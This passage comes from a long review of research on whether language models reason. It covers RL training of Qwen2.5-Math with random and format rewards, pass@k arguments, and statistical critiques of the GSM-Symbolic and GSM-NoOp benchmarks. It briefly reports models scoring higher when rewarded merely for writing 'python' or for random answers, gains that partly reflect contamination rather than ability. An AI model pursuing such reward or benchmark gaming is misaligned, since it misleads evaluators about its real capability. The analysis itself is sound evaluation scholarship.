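The team also encouraged the habit directly by forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which never wrote code on these problems unprompted, lost 21.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores.

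Shao and colleagues then withheld the reward from any answer containing code. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. But the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 and still helped somewhat on AMC and AIME. Code therefore explains only part of the gains, and they present it as a case study. Training can also strengthen other habits, such as avoiding repetition.

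With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then less as it became more accurate in ordinary language. This suggests that it was learning something it couldn't learn from the other rewards.

The two explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of Qwen's solutions to truncated problems, so the model may have learned both the problems and the habit of writing code from web pages with worked solutions in code. Unlike a recalled answer, though, a practised method could still help with a new problem.

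### How noise can have an effect

Neither explanation accounts for how random rewards can favour anything. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than about 20%, the algorithm ignores any further change in the same direction. A token with a probability of 0.10 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.02. Random changes cancel out within the limits, but the upper limit restricts only the less likely tokens, so whatever the model already tends to write becomes even more likely.

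Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping's effect is far too weak to explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao's team had found no robust gain without clipping, but their results varied greatly between random seeds, so a few runs may not be enough to show whether the gains depend on clipping.

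Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it makes fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains from random rewards outside the Qwen2.5 family. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although that run, which had no clipping, later collapsed. This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen, but weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

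Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this issue by testing on synthetic problems. They used copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training. One, from the end of general pre-training, scored 2.5%. Another, saved after a further 5 billion tokens that included more task-focused material, scored 13.5%. They then trained both on the same recorded attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9.

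In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The score of a still later copy of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The questions contained no mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. More likely, the training made it readier to use abilities it already had when asked for a worked solution.

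The highest scores need some caution because picking the best run by its test score uses information about which answers are correct, which the random rewards do not contain. In one set of 16 runs, the best raised the later copy's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The averages are the fairer measure, and they still show that random rewards can help on problems the model has not seen.

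*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, leaves open whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. For Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, a mixture of causes seems most likely. Contamination and sensitivity to prompts and habits are both well established, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the 21.4-point gain.

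Shao's team have become more cautious about what the gain means. In June 2025, they wrote that training must somehow be bringing out useful reasoning the model had learned earlier. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Does correct training add abilities?

If random rewards can only bring out what a model already has, one might ask whether correct rewards do any more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that, so far, they mostly do not. Their measure was pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

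pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A hypothetical benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem at all.

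Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

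With hundreds of attempts, a model might get the right number by luck, so the team checked its reasoning. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program must pass a set of tests. Contamination is harder to rule out than luck for the Qwen results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, since a base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in many attempts.

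Yue and colleagues conclude that training with rewards makes a model sample good solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the original no matter how many attempts they allowed.

One critical reply, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training kept the trained model ahead. Yue and colleagues had left that possibility for others to investigate. Another, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which presents problems in a planned order.

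The best objection is that pass@*k* can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses more old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found this pattern. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others were lost because continued training on problems the model had already mastered narrowed its range of answers. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained one cannot.

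*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between reliability and new ability, because gains on single steps multiply over a long solution. Under Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's formula for exact match, raising accuracy per step from 70% to 95% raises the chance of completing 30 steps from about 1 in 44,000 to about 1 in 5. A model can therefore start solving problems it almost never solved before just by getting better at steps it could already take.

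*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports Yue's side. It reports that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Yue and colleagues were probably right about the training runs they examined, but their results don't support a general limit on reinforcement learning. Whether a problem counts as "solvable" also depends on *k*, the number of attempts allowed. They acknowledge that even random typing would produce a solution with enough attempts. A model that is right once in 256 attempts can write a valid solution, but a user without an answer key can't tell which one it is. Raising the success rate to nine in ten may add no reasoning under the process definition, but it makes the model much more reliable.

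### Controls for a claimed training gain

If the 2025 experiments had used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 and correct rewards, the result would have looked like a 29-point improvement in reasoning. A few more tests can separate the possible causes of the gain.

- **A fair starting score.** Testers should give the untrained model its best ordinary prompt, a few worked examples and a grading program that can read its answers. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat this free alternative.
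- **A run with uninformative rewards.** Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 21.4 of the 29.1 points, so at most about 8 points clearly depended on knowing the right answers. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML recommends such runs as a standard check.
- **Other model families.** An effect that appears only in Qwen may depend on what Qwen read during pre-training.
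- **New problems of the same kind.** These should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and as close as possible to the old benchmark in style and difficulty, which RandomCalculation was not.
- **Several runs and several values of *k*.** Averages over random seeds guard against a lucky run, and a list of problems gained and lost can reveal new abilities that a single pass@*k* figure hides.

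## GSM-Symbolic: the same problems with new names and numbers

Testers can easily make new problems of the same kind by changing the names and numbers in old ones while keeping the story and the solution steps. They then check whether models that solved the original can also solve the variant. This comes close to a direct test of reasoning in the behavioural sense.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems and tested 25 models on the variants. Most of the models scored lower than on the original problems. The team, mostly from Apple, hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. Critics replied that many of the drops could be due to chance and that the new numbers had made the problems harder.

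### From a problem to a template

The team picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. In one of the original problems, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the model must work out how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

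The template replaces these details with variables:

| Variable | Original value | Values the template allows |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | Any from a list of names |
| Relative | Nephew | Nephew, cousin or brother |
| Blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

A program draws values at random and keeps them only if they meet the template's condition. In the toy problem, the blocks, animals, rings and balls must add up to the total. Many other templates require a division to leave no remainder, so that the answer is a whole number. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) quotes one variant of the toy problem. Valeria has 238 toys in all, including 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, so the tube held 90 balls.

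Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of 100 templates and arranged them in 50 test sets, each containing one variant of every template. They checked ten variants of each template by hand and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models solved. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so that a repeated run would give the same answer, except for OpenAI's o1 models, which did not offer that setting.

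### Names, numbers or both

To find out which changes mattered, the team also made sets with only new names and sets with only new numbers. These are the average scores, in per cent, of six models:

| Model | 100 originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
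| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing the names did not hurt performance, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a new name doesn't change the answer, so a model that had memorised the answer would still be right.

Changing the numbers lowered the scores of four models, left Phi-3-medium's unchanged and raised Llama3-8b-instruct's by 1.5 points. In the abstract on Apple's web page for the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless write that the performance of all models declines when only the numbers change. They dropped the word "all" from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

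In the last column, four of the models scored about 3 to 7 points lower when both names and numbers changed than when only the numbers changed, even though changing only the names didn't lower scores. If the numbers in both sets were chosen in the same way, harder arithmetic can't explain the extra drop. Perhaps a familiar name helps a model retrieve a familiar solution, but nobody has tested this.

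The main GSM-Symbolic set changes both names and numbers, and the effect on scores varies a great deal between models. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4% and GPT-4o-mini from 95.0% to 91.7%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. A chart in the paper shows a drop from the full GSM8K test set for every model it includes, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct did slightly better on the variants than on the 100 matching originals.

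Some figures in the full results table were probably copied from one row to another by mistake. For five pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the table gives exactly the same average and standard deviation on the main set, to every printed decimal. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it both have 25.6%, though they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. Llama3-8b and its tuned version both have 74.6%, though they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. As a result, the table seems to show a drop of 24 points for one base model and a gain of 14 for the other. When Długosz and colleagues ran these two base models again, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the main set, and Llama3-8b scored 55.0% and 47.4%. They suggest that differences from the earlier results may come from changed model versions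 or small details of the prompt, but copied figures seem a simpler explanation for these two models.

### Is a fall of eight points luck?

Gemma2-9b-it solved 87 of the 100 original problems. On the 50 sets of variants, it averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points across sets.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such differences with a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as an exact number. The average of 50 scores has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points, so

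*t* = (87.0 − 79.1)/0.42 ≈ 19.

Anything above about 2 counts as significant at the 5% level, so 19 looks overwhelming. But the 87% also comes from a test, and one of only 100 problems. Its standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/100), or 3.4 points. Allowing for both errors gives

*z* = (87.0 − 79.1)/√(3.4² + 0.42²) ≈ 2.3.

A gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The scores are the same, but the evidence is now fairly suggestive rather than overwhelming.

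By the t-test, most of the variant sets would also differ significantly from the average. A set that scored 82%, for example, would be 2.9 points above the average, which gives a *t* of about 7, even though it came from the same templates as the others. A more useful test is how unusual the originals would be as a 51st set. Their score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and a set would be that far out by chance about 1% of the time.

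Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) made the main statistical case against the paper in a blog post, which ICLR published in 2025 as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that two groups with the same true accuracy would differ by at least as much as the observed scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Gemma2-9b-it's scores did not differ significantly. If its true accuracy is about 79% on both kinds of problem, the standard error on 100 problems is 4.1 points instead of 3.4, and *z* drops to 1.9.

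Two of the four significant results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the duplicated figures. The other two are drops of 11.6 points for Phi-2 and 11.5 points for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1.

Ivanova and colleagues also thought that the paper made too much of the variation between sets. Mirzadeh's team found it notable that Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Those gaps are no bigger than one would expect given how spread out the scores were, because the best and worst of 50 random scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13 points for Gemma and 15 for Phi. The spread itself is smaller than chance alone would produce if a model had an independent 79% chance of solving each problem, which would give a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

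### Pairing each variant with its original

Fisher's test has a weakness of its own, because it treats the originals and the variants as unrelated groups of problems. In fact every variant has an original with the same story and the same steps, and a good test compares the two. An invented example with a single set of variants shows how much this matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals solved | 87 | 87 |
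| Variants solved | 79 | 79 |
| Right on the original, wrong on the variant | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong on the original, right on the variant | 0 | 12 |

Both models lose 8 points. Model A's results change on eight problems, all from right to wrong, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Model B's results change on 32 problems, 20 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The average scores don't show this difference. Ivanova's team could not run a paired test because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their results for each problem.

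Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors whenever they compare models. The same applies when comparing two versions of a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), later work by Wang found that pairing can make model comparisons several times more powerful.

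GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 answers come from 100 stories with 50 variants each. A model that can't follow a story will tend to fail most of its variants, so the answers aren't independent. Treating them as independent would put the standard error of Gemma2-9b-it's 79.1% score at about 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts it at about 2.8 points if the score is meant to apply to other stories of this kind. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers.

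### The reply

In an appendix to the later version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions. This concedes slightly too much, since Ivanova's team did find a few significant drops. But Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions, because they don't think an ideal reasoner answers a problem correctly with some probability, like a weighted coin.

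GSM-Symbolic compares a model to a pupil who can solve every grade-school question and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil would always score 50%. Similarly, if a model's success depends on whether it understands a problem, changing the names should not affect the result. But Gemma2-9b sometimes failed a renamed problem after solving the original. The numbers had not changed, so harder arithmetic could not be the reason.

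This is a good argument about consistency, and it fits the behavioural definition of reasoning well, but it supports a different claim from the one in dispute. A model can be inconsistent without scoring lower on average, and new names did not lower the average. The argument also sets a standard that people don't quite meet. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, although they believe, without having tested any people, that human variation on such easy problems is extremely small.

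### Twenty-five models, one set of originals

Another defence of the paper is that nearly all its results point the same way. By the paper's count, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the variants. (The results table gives 22, but GPT-4o is above by only 0.1 points.) If each model were a separate coin toss, the chance of 21 or more heads would be about 1 in 2,200.

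The models' results are not independent, though, because every model took the same 100 original problems. Suppose the original numbers are a little easier than a typical draw from the templates, which raises every model's score by 4 points. If each model's score also has a random error of about 3 points, roughly 23 of the 25 models will score higher on the originals. Those higher scores would share one cause, the easier numbers, so we would learn much more from adding another 100 originals than from adding another 25 models.

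The 25 models are also related to one another. They include base models alongside their tuned versions, several sizes from the same family, and successive releases of the same model. Ivanova and colleagues therefore picked two groups of seven less closely related models, one with the largest model of each line and one with the smallest, and tested whether each group did worse on the variants. The p-values were 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, which they consider weak evidence of a decline. Both tests still relied on the same 100 original problems, so the result might not carry over to others.

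If the decline is real, it could come from contamination, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested, or from variants that are harder than the originals.

### Larger numbers

The toy template can't produce the original problem it was based on, because the original total of 62 is below the template's minimum of 100 and the original answer of 14 is below the minimum of 85. Mirzadeh's team automatically checked that the original values met every condition in a template, but the check evidently did not cover the ranges.

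Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this might lower accuracy. They gave two models simple additions and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. From this they calculated the chance that a model would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's total drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points, and that model had no drop on GSM-Symbolic. The match between the estimates and the actual results is suggestive, but it depends on a single template.

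Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked whether arithmetic errors caused the drop, and concluded that they did not. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But even a small difference adds up over several steps. With four calculations per problem, the chance of getting them all right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. That accounts for about 2 points of Gemma's 8-point drop, so arithmetic errors can explain part of it but probably not most.

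GSM-Symbolic also states that the overall range of numbers "does not increase significantly." Długosz and colleagues tested this on all the whole numbers in the problem texts and found a clear but modest upward shift, which is a confound. At the cutoff where the originals and variants differ most, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the variants (Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic 0.12, p < 0.001).

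### Twenty models retested

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models again and kept the answer to every problem, so they could use a test that takes account of pairing. Their mixed model gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates one further shift for being a variant:

log odds of a right answer = average level + difficulty of this template + shift for variants.

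Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For Phi-2, the shift from original to variant multiplied the odds by 0.23. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving an original problem (odds of 4), its chance on a variant would be about 48% (odds of 0.92). To estimate the uncertainty, the team refitted the model 2,000 times on random selections of templates, keeping each original together with its variants.

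Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and for eight of them the drop was significant at the 5% level. But with 20 tests, about one would be significant by chance even if the variants were no harder. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The table shows odds ratios for the eight models with significant drops before correction, both before and after allowing for the size of the numbers. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

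| Model | Originals | Variants | p | p, corrected | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
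| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mathstral-7b | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Gemma2-9b-it, the model from the worked example, fell from 86.0% to 82.6% this time, and the drop was not significant (p = 0.23).

A result that isn't significant does not show that there was no drop. With an error of about 3 points from the 100 originals, this kind of test will miss a real drop of 5 points more often than not. The retest therefore makes the original claim much less certain but does not show that it is false. The count of 19 out of 20 does not make the claim more certain, because these models took the same 100 originals as before.

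To account for larger numbers, the team added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a problem, so that each extra digit adds about one. Sophie's problem scores 5.1 and Valeria's 7.4. When the team added this measure to the statistical model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight language models: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. Długosz and colleagues correctly say that number size accounts for significance in half of the cases, but the odds ratios suggest a smaller influence. Measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio, allowing for number size removes about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini but only about a fifth for Gemma-2b.

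They then varied the prompt to look for causes. In two of the new formats the models wrote Python functions and a computer did the arithmetic. Another had them list the known quantities before solving the problem. The results suggested different causes for different models:

- Phi-2's drop persisted when the prompt was in ordinary language and disappeared with code, which suggests weak arithmetic.
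- Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when it listed the quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma2-9b and Mathstral dropped only with the original wording of the prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. For these two, the team found no explanation except learned patterns.
- Llama3-8b often gave no answer at all in the new ordinary-language formats, as if following the format and solving the problem were too much at once.

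The team presents these causes as hypotheses, and some rest on very few answers. With a simple reworded prompt, Gemma-2b solved 21 of the 100 original problems and scored 10.9% on the variants. When it had to list the quantities, it solved 12 of the originals and scored 14.5% on the variants. Its drop from originals to variants disappeared largely because it did worse on the originals.

One of Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1's answers shows how hard it can be to separate arithmetic errors from reasoning errors. In a problem about Valeria's toys, it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is an addition error and the second looks more like a failure to understand the question, but exact-match scoring gives zero for either.

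The retest included no frontier model. It covered 20 models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and left out the four from OpenAI because of cost and practical difficulties. Evidence on somewhat newer models comes from *GSM-SEM* (2026), which rewords GSM8K problems more freely. Before any filtering of the new problems, Grok 3's score dropped by 1.1% and the scores of two Llama 4 models by about 1.4%. Only the Llama 4 drops were statistically significant. With the strictest filter, the drops grew to between 12% and 14%. Filtering changes which problems are in the test, so it may also change how hard they are.

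### Added clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A set called P1 adds a clause to every problem. In this one, the price drops further, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. P2 adds a second clause, a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

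| Model | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

GSM-Symbolic interprets the growing losses in accuracy as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But a constant error rate per step would also cut the score by a constant factor with each extra step, as in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's formula for exact match. Ivanova and colleagues make this point about arithmetic, where they say accuracy would fall exponentially even if a model always chose the right operations.

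GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation well. The first added clause (P1) multiplies its score by 0.88, and the second (P2) by 0.89. Gemma2-9b-it fits it badly, with factors of 0.86 and 0.61. A constant factor would have put its P2 score at about 59%. The second clause may require more steps than the first, and Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a clause need not add exactly one. But arithmetic slips can't account for a fall this steep, since 97.1% of the equations Gemma wrote on P2 were right. It seems to have had trouble putting the steps of longer problems together.

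Scores also varied more from set to set on the longer problems, which the paper presents as further evidence of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that random variation is largest when a model solves about half the problems, so the spread should grow as scores fall from 80% or 90% towards 50%. This explains why the spread grew, but perhaps not by how much. On 100 independent problems the standard deviation can't exceed 5 points, yet on P2 it was 6.0 for Gemma2-9b-it and 6.3 for Phi-3.5-mini.

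The team also tested whether training would help with the harder problems. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 P1 problems from separate templates, which raised its P1 score slightly but lowered its P2 score. They conclude that more training data will not improve reasoning in language models, which is a lot to infer from one small model and one kind of problem.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results for OpenAI's reasoning models point the other way. o1-mini lost about 5 points between the main set and P2, and o1-preview did not decline, scoring 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%. They acknowledge that o1-preview was robust at every level of difficulty, and they base their case against it on another set, in which the sentence added to each problem is irrelevant to the answer. If a steep fall on P2 is evidence that Gemma2-9b-it was not reasoning, then steady scores should count as evidence that o1-preview was,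 at least on problems of this length.

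## GSM-NoOp: problems with an irrelevant sentence added

Mirzadeh and colleagues base their case against o1-preview on GSM-NoOp, a set of problems that each contain an added statement that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing. A model that understands the problem should ignore the statement, yet all 25 models scored lower when it was included.

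### The kiwi problem

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis, and the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

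The idea goes back to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), who added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* and found that a single such sentence could make models fail problems they otherwise solved.

These are some of the 2024 results for GSM-NoOp, in per cent and percentage points:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop |
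|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The statistical objections to the main GSM-Symbolic results are weak for GSM-NoOp, because the drops are too large to be due to chance. Larger numbers in the problems can't explain the drops either, because GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp use the same templates.

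The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 65%", a figure that is easy to misread. It matches Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points from the full GSM8K test set to GSM-NoOp (83.7 − 18.0 = 65.7). Comparing GSM-NoOp with the template variants is fairer, because they differ only in the added statement, and gives a drop of 62.7 points. By either measure, Phi-3-mini's drop is the largest of the 25, and the best model lost about a quarter as much.

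### Worked examples in the prompt

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one version, all eight were variants of the test question, solved in full and without the irrelevant statement. The main models' scores stayed within their usual range of variation. In the other version, the examples were different GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant statements. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The team concludes that the problem is too deep for a few examples to fix.

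By contrast, Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that worked examples with irrelevant sentences made models more robust. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information also helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report testing such an instruction.

The experiment with eight versions of the same question is odd evidence for pattern matching, because a model that only copies familiar steps should do very well when the prompt shows the correct steps eight times. Some of the weaker models did improve a great deal. The models that didn't improve must have responded to the new statement in some way. A person who read eight versions without small kiwis and a ninth that mentioned them might also conclude that they were there for a reason. The examples from other GSM-NoOp problems make that explanation less plausible, but the paper describes the outcome for only two models.

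### Statements that could be relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues think models were trained on problems in which every statement was needed, and so learned to turn statements into operations without understanding them. For instance, models tend to treat a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context. This explains why the wrong answers are so systematic. But someone who understood the problem would give the same wrong answers if they took the added statement to be part of it, so whether these answers show a lack of understanding depends a lot on how the statement is worded.

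In one problem from the paper, a loaf of sourdough costs $9 and a muffin costs $3. Someone buys ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if we plan to donate three loaves and two muffins from the purchase. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, because donating the items doesn't change what they cost. o1-preview and o1-mini both compared the seven loaves and eight muffins that were left, and answered $63 − $24 = $39. That reading seems fair by the standards of ordinary conversation, because the question makes the donation a condition, and it is strange to include a condition that changes nothing.

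The wording is a weaker excuse for the wrong answer in the inflation problem. Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The solver has to work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. o1-preview cut every price by 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. The wording invites the solver to use the 10%, but $261.90 is wrong on any sensible reading.

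The kiwi problem falls somewhere in between. Size doesn't affect a count, but a reader could take the word "but" to mean that the small kiwis are an exception. Under the behavioural definition of reasoning, a failure on GSM-NoOp counts against a model only if the added statement is irrelevant, which is disputed for some of these problems.

### How people do on similar problems

The paper gives no human scores for GSM-NoOp. Psychologists have studied similar mistakes for decades, however, and people make plenty of them.

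Schoolchildren learn early to use every number in a problem. Textbooks generally imply that they should, as Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) note in *Word problems*, a review of the research. They describe a study in which 97 first and second graders were told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age from the numbers. Older pupils do better, but Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, found that extraneous information still reduced accuracy among 140 eighth graders.

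Adults have the same weakness. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, gave 1,794 people one question each, with either easy or harder numbers:

| Problem | Tempting mistake | Correct, easy numbers | Correct, harder numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joey buys only chips. Given the prices of water, chips and gum, how much does he spend? | Adding all three prices | 73% | 58% |
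| Billy has some pens and gives away some pencils. How many pens are left? | Subtracting the pencils | 90% | 72% |
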